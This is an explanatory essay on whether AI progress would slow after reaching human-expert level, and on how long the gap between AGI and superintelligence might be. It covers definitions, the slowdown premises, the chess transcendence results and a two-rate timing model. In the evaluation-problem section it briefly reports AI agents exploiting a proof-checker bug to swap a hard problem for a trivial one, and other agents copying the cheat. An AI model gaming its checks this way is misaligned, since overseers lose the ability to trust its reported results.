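# Would AI slow down after matching human experts? The predicted gap between AGI and superintelligence

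## Human-level AI, superintelligence and the interval between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than people in virtually all domains. Researchers have not agreed on exactly where either begins, and their estimates of the time between the two range from days to decades.

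One view is that the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence will last years. Today's leading AI systems learn largely from what people have already written and worked out, so they can approach the level of human experts quickly. Once they surpass the experts, they have nobody left to copy, and progress should slow because further gains have to come from trying things nobody has tried. This predicted drop in pace is the human-level slowdown.

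Baking illustrates why progress might slow once AI matches human experts. A beginner with a good sourdough recipe can make a decent loaf within a few weekends, because earlier bakers found the proportions and timings by trial and error and wrote them down. To bake a better loaf than any baker has managed, she has to experiment, and most of her changes will make the bread worse. Learning from the recipe is catch-up progress, which is improvement towards a level that people have already reached and recorded. Frontier progress is improvement beyond what any person has done. The analogy makes the case for a slowdown look stronger than it is in one respect, since a baker has one oven and an AI developer can run thousands of trials at once.

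### Where AGI and superintelligence begin

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured superintelligence against the best individual minds. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues on what might follow human-level AI, sets a lower threshold for AGI and a higher one for superintelligence than most writers do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a third threshold. It reports a survey, so it needed a definition of AGI that respondents could put a date to.

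| Definition | Whom the AI must match or beat | On what | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | The median person | Most cognitive tasks | None |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale commercially; running cost at most five times that of equivalent human labour |
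| Superintelligence, Bostrom | The best human brains, by a wide margin | Practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills | Must be a single intellect, though it may run on many computers |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | A collective of many AI instances may count as one ASI |

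Bostrom does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do things no individual can, but in many fields they perform much worse than one brain. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. Genewein and colleagues require an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform such organisations. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of expert-level people working together on one problem for ten years, with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. They fix the date because better tools make people more capable. A group with unlimited tools and time could build a superintelligence first and then hand it the problem, so no AI could ever beat them.

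Other definitions don't specify which humans the AI is compared with. Google (2025) describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which could mean an average adult or a specialist. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's careful wording gives two standards. Its main definition sets the bar at the 90th percentile, while a footnote in the same post refers to top human performance, which is a noticeably harder test.

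### How the endpoints set the length

The interval is the calendar time between AGI and superintelligence, given a stated definition of each. Changing either definition changes the interval, even if the machines do the same things.

Under the definitions used by Genewein and colleagues, a system that only matches good human experts across the board falls between AGI and ASI, so their interval includes the progress from median person to expert. By the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, the same system has only just reached AGI, so the interval starts after that progress. This difference matters for the slowdown argument because AI has plenty of expert work to copy. Progress from median to expert should therefore be fast, and an interval that starts at the median person mixes this catch-up with whatever follows. The cleanest test would start at the level of the best human experts, because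 past that point there is no better human work to copy.

Bostrom also describes a "weak superintelligence", an intellect with about the abilities of a human brain but much faster. He points out that if processors double in speed every 18 months, human-level AI would reach this level after a few doublings, with no new software. Three doublings take four and a half years and make the system eight times as fast. *From AGI to ASI* instead compares an ASI with an imagined research effort. If 20,000 experts work for ten years, they put in 200,000 person-years, and an ASI has to outdo them within one year. A single system at eight times human speed supplies eight person-years in that time. Person-years are a crude measure of ability, and running many copies would close part of the gap, but the two thresholds for superintelligence are clearly far apart.

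*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a different starting point, when AI systems together contribute as much research effort as human researchers do. AI research effort then grows about fivefold a year for a decade in the paper's conservative scenario, and 25-fold in its aggressive one. This starting point depends on how many systems are running as well as how capable each one is, so it may not fall in the same year as AGI defined by the ability of a single system.

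The Forecasting Research Institute's test for AGI also limits cost, so a system that costs ten times as much as human labour fails it, however capable the system is. Neither definition of superintelligence in the table has a cost limit. If the Institute's test is paired with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, superintelligence could, in principle, arrive before AGI.

Forecast dates in surveys can depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, compares two questions from one large expert survey. The median answer was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which RAND interprets as also requiring businesses to put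 the machines to work. Even when the definition stayed the same, different framings shifted estimates by ten to 15 years, which is longer than a predicted gap of, say, five years between AGI and superintelligence. Some of the error should cancel when one person dates both events using the same set of definitions, but subtracting one survey's AGI date from another survey's superintelligence date is close to meaningless.

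People can also lengthen the interval on purpose. Bostrom (2026) finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, for many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to AGI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. Such a pause would add calendar time even if the technology had not become harder to improve.

### Uneven abilities

Real AI systems are good at some things and oddly bad at others, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier, but all these definitions treat ability as if it rose evenly across tasks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) traces the name to an experiment with 758 consultants. A language model greatly improved their work on tasks within its abilities, but consultants who used it did worse on a task that was about as hard but beyond the model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds the same unevenness in comparisons with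 experts. Frontier models have matched or passed human performance on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics, but the software and research engineering tasks they can complete are still far shorter than those professionals routinely carry out.

There may never be a day on which AI "reaches human level". Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, because current models already are. In *Superintelligent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky grades performance within a domain as subhuman, par-human (about as good as most people), weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman, or optimal (impossible to improve on, as with perfect play in tic-tac-toe). He defines superintelligence as being strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain, so AI would reach it only when its weakest domains met that standard.

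A hypothetical case shows how much the definition of AGI can distort the measured interval. Suppose human work draws on ten abilities. In 2030 a system reaches the human level in six of them, and by 2033 it is far beyond people in nine. It reaches the human level in the tenth only in 2037 and goes far beyond it in 2038. If superintelligence means being far beyond people in all ten, the interval is eight years when AGI means human level on *most* abilities, but one year when it means human level on *all* of them. The eight-year interval reflects the tenth ability's late arrival at the human level rather than a slowdown there, since the system went far beyond that level a year later.

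In the "progress slows" scenario of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the AI systems of 2030 have deep knowledge and handle standard forms of reasoning well, but they lack a robust ability to learn new skills and can manage physical tasks only in controlled settings. Either could be the ability that lags behind the rest. This is one of several scenarios, and it describes a slowdown *before* full human-level AI. An observer who had already dated AGI to these systems because of their knowledge and reasoning could easily mistake it for a slowdown at human level.

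### Slow, moderate and fast takeoff

The older term for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence is "takeoff". Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. These categories are so wide that six months and nine years both count as moderate, although governments could do far more in nine years.

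*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, sets out the simple model behind his forecast:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to increase after AI reached human level, first because success would attract money and talent, and then because the AI would contribute. He used "crossover" for the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. He also expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. The guide lays out the argument premise by premise and finds it unconvincing.

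In these terms, the human-level slowdown is a claim that recalcitrance jumps once AI has caught up with the experts. Bostrom had a reason to expect the reverse, since a machine of human-level intelligence could quickly read the whole internet and become much better. A participant in the group's discussion asked why such a machine would not have read most of it before reaching that level. That is roughly what happened with language models. Their developers trained them on internet text from the start, so this particular gain comes before human level and is not available again afterward.

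### How AI systems learn

Developers build a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, they feed a neural network (a program with billions of adjustable numbers) an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm repeatedly nudges the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. A network has to learn some chemistry to predict a chemist's next sentence well.

Pretraining on human text is a form of *imitation learning*, training a system to reproduce human outputs. Developers usually follow it with more imitation learning on worked examples of good answers. Imitation is efficient because each example already contains the solution. It also limits the system to what its examples contain, though a model trained on the work of thousands of specialists may know more than any one of them.

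In *reinforcement learning*, a system makes attempts, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody needs to know the solution in advance, so the method has no built-in limit at human level. It does need a reliable way to score attempts, and a learner that starts from nothing wastes a great many of them. *Reason to Play* (2026) compared learners on unfamiliar games. Within 1,600 steps, two programs that rely on reinforcement learning rarely got past the first or second level, while frontier reasoning models reached the fourth to sixth on average, about as fast as human players. The reasoning models could use what they had learned in earlier training, much of it copied from people. That training also included reinforcement learning, so the result shows the value of a head start and doesn't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

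*Effective compute* is computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. If a new algorithm needs a third of the computation to train an equally good model, effective compute triples on the same hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. They round the product, 11.25, down to ten. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They leave open how much this would increase ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times the effective compute of the step before, tenfold growth a year yields only linear progress.

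### Two meanings of "catch-up"

The slowdown argument is about AI catching up with people. Researchers who measure algorithms use the phrase "catch-up algorithmic progress" for a different kind of catching up, the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an ability that some earlier AI system already has.

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made neural networks famous in 2012, has since fallen about threefold a year. For recent language models, they report that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five to tenfold a year on one estimate and 13-fold on another, partly because of price competition. If the cost of computation for a given job fell at a cautious rate of fourfold a year, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years.

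The price of matching the best AI model could keep falling for years even if the frontier stopped advancing tomorrow, so cheaper AI is weak evidence against a slowdown at human level. Lower costs could also make a slowdown less likely indirectly, because developers who pay less for each run can afford more of the trials that frontier progress depends on.

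## The argument that progress slows at the human level

The case for a human-level slowdown has four premises:

1. Much of the ability of current AI systems comes from data that people made.
2. Systems learn little from that data beyond what people can already do.
3. The substitutes, such as reinforcement learning, simulation and real experiments, build general ability more slowly.
4. New results get harder to find as a field advances.

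Genewein and colleagues describe what would follow from these premises. If AI's rapid gains on benchmarks come from mastering knowledge that people have already defined and can check, AI would pull away from human reasoning more slowly than it is now approaching it. They treat this as an open question, not a forecast. Economists see a similar pattern in poorer countries, which can grow quickly by adopting existing technology and then slow down as they run out of things to adopt.

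### How much ability comes from human-made data

A few years ago hardly anyone would have disputed the first premise, because pretraining on human text made up most of a language model's training. Since then, according to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often consist of artificial reinforcement learning tasks and carefully chosen data, have started to use as much compute as general pretraining, or more.

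Even if a model uses most of its training compute for reinforcement learning, though, most of its range of abilities can still come from human text. The model can't be rewarded for a correct proof until it produces one, and pretraining on human text makes the first correct attempts likely enough for reinforcement learning to work.

The change in training methods is still a problem for the slowdown argument. Developers have been moving from copying towards trial and reward while AI is below the human level in many fields. If trial and reward is the slower method, progress should already be slowing, but Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that AI has recently been saturating benchmarks faster. A defender can answer that the fastest gains have come in the few fields where trial and reward works unusually well. That may be right, but it makes the argument depend heavily on the third premise.

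### The data wall and the abstraction barrier

The *data wall* is a shortage of training data. Developers want more text for each larger model, and people don't write new text fast enough. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Images, audio and video would help for a while, but people may not produce those fast enough either.

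Models can write text themselves. Unfortunately, a model that trains on its own raw output, round after round, tends to stall or get worse. Genewein and colleagues describe a more promising version:

- The model spends extra computation on a problem, for example by trying many answers and keeping the best one.
- The result is better than the model's first guess, so the developer trains the next model on it.
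- The new model's first guesses are better than the old model's were, and the cycle starts again from there.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, reached superhuman strength through a loop of this kind. The loop only works if there is a way to judge which answers are better, such as the final result in a board game.

The data wall has no specific connection to the human level. Training text could run short while models are still worse than experts, which would delay AGI but might not change how long it then takes to reach superintelligence.

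The *abstraction barrier*, a hypothesis from Genewein's co-author Alexander Lerchner, would put the slowdown at the human level. It holds that systems trained mainly on human writing may be unable to get past the concepts people have already formed. For example, a model trained on a physics textbook gets the idea of force ready-made and can combine it with other ideas in ways nobody has tried. But somebody first had to come up with that idea by watching objects fall and collide, and training on the textbook gives the model no practice at that step. If Lerchner is right, current models seem superhuman only because of their speed and memory.

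Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual quantity of text, but with its content limited to what scientists knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

This test is demanding, since no person in 1650 could have reached general relativity either. Physicists needed more than two centuries after Newton to get there. A fairer question is whether the model could take the next step, such as going from Kepler's description of the planets' orbits to a law of gravity. The thought experiment leaves that open, and far too little writing survives from before Newton to run it at full scale.

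### Predicting people can be harder than being one

One reply to the second premise is that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. The best-known version is in Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). One of his examples is a list in which each line has a number followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. Writing a line is easy, because the writer picks the primes first and multiplies them. A model predicting the line from left to right is given the product first and has to factorise it to predict the primes, which nobody knows a practical way to do for large numbers.

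Scientific papers have the same asymmetry. A chemist writes the results section by running an experiment and recording what happened. A model that correctly predicted the results from the methods section alone would get them without the experiment the chemist needed.

An earlier post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, which was online by March 2023, makes the same point with chess engines. Suppose the training text includes games played by Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person. A model would predict those games more accurately if it could play at Stockfish's level, even though a person uploaded them. Text that people put online can therefore include things no person could have done.

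Yudkowsky is right that a model can still lower its error after it matches people at predicting text. Commenters on his post distinguished this from a stronger claim that readers might easily infer, that models trained this way will go far beyond people. The training objective can leave plenty of room for improvement without any given network coming close to using it.

Language models are already much more accurate than people at guessing the next word, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025). The paper highlights two reasons, which are better memory for the training text and better memory for the words that came just before. Neither is the ability to form a new scientific concept. Some further gains in prediction would also be of little use, since getting better at guessing which synonym a stranger will choose would not make a model a better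 chemist. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore a strong argument against a hard limit at the human level, but a much weaker one against a slowdown.

### Chess models that outplay the people they copied

Human text also has many authors, and a model that pooled their specialities would be far more capable than any one person, as a commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* pointed out. Gaining those abilities would still be catch-up progress.

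Averaging can do slightly more. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, looked for cases in which a model does better than *every* expert whose behaviour it learned from:

Average score of the model > average score of the best single expert

They first proved that, in their simplified setting, a perfect imitator can't score higher than the best expert. It makes each choice as often as the experts do on average, so its score is the average of theirs.

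The improvement comes from a setting called *temperature*, which controls how a model turns its predictions into choices. At a temperature of 1, a chess model that gives a move a 40% probability plays it 40% of the time. Near 0, it almost always plays the move with the highest probability, which works like a majority vote among the experts.

Averaging people's choices removes the mistakes that differ between them but reinforces the ones they share. Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and spread the other 60% evenly over three bad moves, and no two players share a bad move. A model trained to imitate all three would give the best move a probability of 40% and each of the nine bad moves less than 7%. At a temperature of 1, it would play the best move 40% of the time, the same as the players. Near 0, it would play the best move practically every time.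 But if all three players made the same bad move 60% of the time, the model would make that move practically every time at a temperature near 0.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with small language models of 50 million parameters each. They drew the training data from about a billion chess games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit of 1000, 1300, or 1500. Each model learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, without being given a board or the rules. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

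| Highest-rated player in the training data | Result at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | Played at around 1500 |
| 1300 | Played at around 1500 |
| 1500 | Did not surpass the players in its data |

The researchers then looked for the source of the improvement in the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. It also chose Stockfish's preferred move about 30% of the time, up from 23%. A weak player can play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, so a vote that removes a few blunders can help a lot.

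The gains shrank as the players got better, from roughly 500 rating points for the weakest group to 200 for the middle one and nothing for the strongest. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because the data with higher rating limits contained less varied moves in common positions, so there was less disagreement to average out. It's also possible that a model this small, playing without a board, can't get much past 1500 whatever it trains on. If Zhang and colleagues' explanation is right, averaging helps least with the strongest experts, the people AI would have to surpass to avoid a slowdown.

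The researchers say that the effect is not evidence of solutions that "a human expert would be incapable of devising". Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, later distinguished three ways a model can outperform its sources. It can remove their errors ("skill denoising"), draw on the right expert for each question ("skill selection"), or extend what the experts know to new cases ("skill generalization"). Their experiments with simulated experts showed that several kinds of diversity in the data help. Only generalisation could produce frontier progress, but because the experts were simulated, the experiments can't establish how far it would take a model in real science.

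The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. A model can learn more from human data than any one person knows, and can sometimes perform a little better than its best source. These experiments give no reason to think that copying alone would let a model do much better than that.

### Learning without people to copy

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compared language models with game-playing programs in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. AlphaGo Zero, another DeepMind program, learned Go by playing huge numbers of games against itself. It went straight past the human level because the rules of Go provide an objective way to rate play of any quality. But even the later AlphaZero could play only three games, and it couldn't handle card games or anything else that involved chance or hidden information. Ord guesses that language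 models are thousands of times more general, though he says this is hard to quantify.

Those programs learned by trial and reward and became superhuman in a very narrow area. Language models learned from human text, which gave them enormous range, but at roughly human skill or below. Developers now combine the two methods, hoping to get both superhuman skill and wide range.

Ord thought in July 2026 that the recent leaps were concentrated in tasks where a computer can check the answer. Models improved so much at mathematics and programming because they could attempt a problem, find out whether they had succeeded, and repeat this many times. Most work can't be checked this way. In Ord's example, an AI that had to learn to run a café profitably by trial and error might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

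One reason is that a model gets little feedback from each trial. A model that reads a 1,000-word proof is corrected at every word, while one that writes its own proof of that length may only be told at the end whether it is right. In mathematics, developers can make up for this with millions of attempts, because a computer can check each one quickly. This is harder for a task like running a café, where a single attempt can take a year to fail.

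Checking a system's answers also gets harder as the system improves. People can judge an answer if they could have produced it, or can at least follow it. They are much worse at judging strategic advice from a system that understands the situation better than they do, and a model that learns from their ratings may just learn to sound convincing. Genewein and colleagues call this the *evaluation problem*. Automated tests are faster but have flaws. The report describes a simulated mathematics conference in which an AI agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents heard about the bug and started using it too, although some reported the cheating.

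### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, are much more optimistic about trial and reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI will come to learn mainly from experience, meaning data it generates by acting and seeing what happens. They accept the first half of the slowdown argument. They think progress from human data is already slowing in areas such as mathematics and coding, and that this data can't contain breakthroughs beyond current human understanding. But they disagree with the argument about what comes next, because an agent keeps generating new data as it acts, and that data gets better as the agent does.

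Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. For other fields, they suggest rewards based on measurements of the world instead of human ratings. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results.

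AlphaProof doesn't count against Ord's argument, because a computer can check every proof. The health and education examples are better evidence, because they identify usable rewards outside mathematics. But a tutor that learns from exam scores has to wait for the exams, and running ten thousand copies of it would collect more results without getting them any sooner. It might also teach children to pass exams and little else. Silver and Sutton make a good case that AI can keep improving without people to copy, but a weaker case that it can do so at the same pace in every field.

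Simulation could shorten the wait. Genewein and colleagues note that developers with a good simulator can collect more experience simply by adding computing power. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned this way from a very large set of automatically generated tasks. But developers have to understand a domain well before they can simulate it, and nobody can simulate new organisms or long-range weather precisely enough. An AI may propose a new biological mechanism in seconds, but confirming it still takes an experiment, which can go no faster than the chemical reactions involved.

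Whether progress slows depends a lot on how well skills transfer. If training by trial and reward on mathematics and code also makes a model better at law, management and experimental biology, it could take over from training on human text with little slowdown. If most of the gains stay in mathematics and code, general ability will have to come from slower sources. Some transfer seems likely, since careful reasoning helps with almost anything, but reasoning alone can't supply local knowledge, such as what a café's customers want for breakfast.

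### New results get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues provide the standard evidence for the fourth premise in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treat progress in a technology as the product of two things:

Growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Genewein and colleagues cite the finding that keeping up that pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributes about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues found falling productivity in other fields too, and concluded that ideas generally get harder to find.

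But Moore's law kept going throughout this period, because the industry hired more researchers as the research got harder. Falling productivity slows progress only if effort doesn't grow fast enough to make up for it. Genewein and colleagues argue that artificial researchers would be far easier to add than human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many of them for the same money after about 15 months. That calculation covers only their thinking, and they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. The main dispute about automated AI research is whether their extra effort would outpace the rising difficulty.

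AI has diminishing returns of its own. Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving a language model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computation. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, each halving would take six years. But AI already faced these diminishing returns while it was quickly catching up with people, so they can't explain a slowdown specifically at the human level.

The rising difficulty of discovery matters more at the human level because a model that is catching up can copy what people have already discovered, however hard it was to find. Once it has learned everything in the textbooks, it has to make new discoveries itself, which may be very hard in an old field.

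### Which premises a slowdown needs

Progress would slow noticeably around the human level only if the first three premises all hold. If human data were not the main source of ability, running out of it would matter little. If models could learn from that data to do far more than people can, progress would continue past the human level. If trial, simulation and experiment built general ability just as quickly as human data, developers could switch to them without a noticeable slowdown.

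The argument doesn't need the fourth premise, that difficulty rises. Rising difficulty alone slows progress gradually, with no special connection to human ability, and adding it to the other three premises makes progress after the drop even slower.

An argument that needs several premises to be true is weaker than it feels. Someone who gives each of the first three an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the combination only 51%. The claim that substitutes are slower seems the least likely to deserve even 80%, because it depends on how well skills transfer from checkable tasks to other tasks. However, AI progress could still happen to slow at about the same time for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of money or chips.

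The premises may also hold only in some fields. Mathematical results can be checked easily and reliably, so AI might pass the best mathematicians without slowing down. The slowdown could be severe in running a hospital, where the results of a decision can take years to appear. Since superintelligence means being far ahead of people in virtually every domain, the slowest fields would determine when AI reaches it.

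### A slowdown is different from a ceiling

A slowdown lowers the rate at which AI improves but, unlike a ceiling, doesn't stop it from improving. Suppose AI gains ten points a year on some scale until it matches human experts, and two points a year afterwards. It would still gain the next ten points, but in five years instead of one.

The abstraction barrier could imply either a ceiling on AI progress or a slowdown. Lerchner's strong claim is that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, and that only an agent with experiences can connect symbols to the physical world. That would be a ceiling for any single system of the present kind, but the claim depends on a disputed theory about experience and computation. The weaker claim is that AI has to test new concepts against reality, so its progress depends on the speed of experiments. This is enough for a slowdown, because experiments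 take time, and it doesn't require the disputed theory.

The word "plateau" has caused some confusion. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) used it in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* for the view that large language models will stop improving before they can transform the world. In June 2026 he added a note saying he regretted the word. He pointed out that chess engines show no sign of a plateau, since each new version of Stockfish still easily beats the last. He had meant that language models might keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter a lot.

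He gives the example of a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. A chess engine would score 50% every year, no matter how much its chess improved. Someone who saw only the total score would conclude that the engine had stopped getting better.

Byrnes also expects that researchers will eventually build transformative AI by some other method, and thinks 10 or 20 years is more than enough time for new techniques to mature. If he is right, even a true ceiling on language models would only delay superintelligence for as long as it took to find a better method.

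## How a slowdown translates into years

The same slowdown could delay superintelligence by months or by decades. A steep drop in pace adds little delay if superintelligence is only slightly beyond AGI, and AI systems that speed up research can make up some or all of the lost time. A small model shows how these effects combine.

### A model with two rates

Suppose one number measures AI ability, and AI gains *g* units a year before the slowdown. Afterwards it gains *s* times as much, so s = 1/4 means a quarter of the old pace. *D* is the distance in units from AGI to superintelligence. The research speed-up, *m*, is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the pace of AI progress, compared with people working without it. The interval *T*, in years, is distance divided by speed:

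T = D / (s × m × g)

The values in this table are invented. AI gains 15 units a year before the slowdown (g = 15), and superintelligence is 30 units beyond AGI (D = 30).

| Slowdown (s) | Research speed-up (m) | Units gained per year | Interval (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1) | None (1) | 15 | 2 years |
| 1/4 | None (1) | 3.75 | 8 years |
| 1/4 | 2 | 7.5 | 4 years |
| 1/4 | 4 | 15 | 2 years |
| 1/4 | 10 | 37.5 | 0.8 years |

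The speed-up exactly cancels the slowdown when

m = 1/s

so a drop to a quarter of the old pace takes a fourfold speed-up to offset. Neither D nor g appears in this condition. Two people can disagree completely about how far away superintelligence is and still agree on whether a given speed-up would make up for a given slowdown.

It also follows that AI could keep up its pace past the human level even if the slowdown argument is right, because a speed-up might offset the slowdown. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes something similar in 2025, when a shortage of good internet text made progress slower than it would otherwise have been, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept the overall pace up.

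Forethought, a research organisation, expects a one-time slowdown when training data must be better than human experts can supply. It suggests that each step might then take 50% longer, which corresponds to s = 2/3. That would stretch the hypothetical two-year interval to three years, and a speed-up of only 1.5 would cancel the slowdown. The 50% figure is only an illustration, but it shows that someone can accept the slowdown argument and still expect a fairly short delay.

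A one-time slowdown also doesn't stop any acceleration already under way. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months, and the slowdown makes each take 50% longer, they would take 18, 12 and 7.5 months. The whole sequence takes about a year longer, but each step is still shorter than the one before.

### When the speed-up grows

The research speed-up probably won't reach its final value as soon as AGI arrives. If it starts at 1 and doubles every year, with s still at 1/4, the interval is about 2.7 years. After two years the speed-up reaches 4 and AI is again gaining 15 units a year, but it has covered only about 16 of the 30 units. The rest takes another eight or nine months.

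It's easy to use the wrong value for m in the formula. Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, warns against counting the same acceleration twice. If AI assistance was already making research 1.5 times as fast when progress was measured at 15 units a year, people alone would have made only 10 units a year. With s at 1/4, a fourfold speed-up over that human-only pace gives an interval of three years instead of two. Progress of 15 units a year would then require a sixfold speed-up.

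The speed-up may also apply to only part of AI progress. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) attributes about half of current progress to more computing power for training, and the rest to better software. If AI makes software progress four times as fast but computing power grows at its old rate, total progress is only 2.5 times as fast. The interval in the invented example is then 3.2 years, and software progress would have to be seven times as fast to cancel the slowdown.

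### When the slowdown starts late or changes

If AGI means matching the median person, AI will still have experts to copy at that point, so the slowdown might start only after, say, the first ten units. With no speed-up, those ten units would take eight months and the remaining 20 would take five years and four months, making the interval six years instead of eight.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general form that covers a pace that changes along the way. Let A stand for ability and f(A) for the rate of progress when ability is at A. A small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years, and adding up all the small gains gives the time needed to climb from a starting level A₀ to a target A′:

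t = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to A′

If the rate is constant, this reduces to distance divided by speed. If the rate falls from 15 units a year at AGI to 3.75 at superintelligence, dropping by the same percentage with each unit gained, the interval is about 4.3 years. A sudden drop to 3.75 gave eight years.

Whether the slowdown is lasting or temporary matters just as much. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era blog post from Second Thoughts, expects this stage to last years if not decades. It suggests that complex problems may get so much harder that pushing far past talented people becomes increasingly expensive. On that view, s keeps falling. If the gradual decline in the last example continued at the same rate, the 30 units after superintelligence would take another 17 years.

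Forethought describes a slowdown that could be temporary, which it calls a "paradigm tax". Today's systems learned about current AI methods from a vast number of human tutorials, discussions and programs. Nobody will have written comparable material about the methods that AI invents, so AI will initially be worse at using them. Forethought expects better learning techniques to remove this disadvantage. If this disadvantage held s at 1/4 for the first ten units and s then returned to 1, the interval would be four years.

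The paradigm tax also shows that s and m may not be independent. An AI that understands its own new methods poorly is a worse AI researcher, so the research speed-up would shrink just when developers needed it to offset the slowdown.

### When only some domains slow down

So far, the model has applied the same slowdown to all abilities. Suppose instead that AI keeps its old pace in mathematics and other checkable domains, and slows to a quarter of that pace everywhere else. If each domain has 30 units to go and there is no speed-up, AI becomes superintelligent at mathematics after two years and at running a hospital after eight. The interval is therefore eight years if superintelligence is defined as covering all domains, but it could be two if the definition requires only most domains and most of those on its list are checkable.

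Faster research would shorten both times, but perhaps not equally. A tenfold speed-up in mathematics could bring the date for mathematics forward to about ten weeks after AGI. Hospitals would still have to wait for results, so the speed-up there might stay close to 1 and their date would barely move. The interval would still be nearly eight years, even though AI research had become much faster.

Forethought gives a reason to expect a shorter lag. It thinks AI could first become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre, and then design a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Developers could collect enough real-world data for such an algorithm in a few months. In the model, the slow domains would speed up sharply partway through. That could bring the last domain's date forward by years, but only if the new algorithm arrives early and works as well for hospitals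 as for research.

### How far away superintelligence is

Nobody knows D. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid inventing a scale of ability by expressing distance as the number of years that people would need to cover it without AI assistance, on a fixed supply of hardware. The formula then becomes

T = human-only years / m

A distance in human-only years already includes any slowdown. In the invented example, the distance is two human-only years if progress keeps its pace and eight if it slows to a quarter of that pace. Someone who expects a slowdown should therefore give a longer distance and not apply s again.

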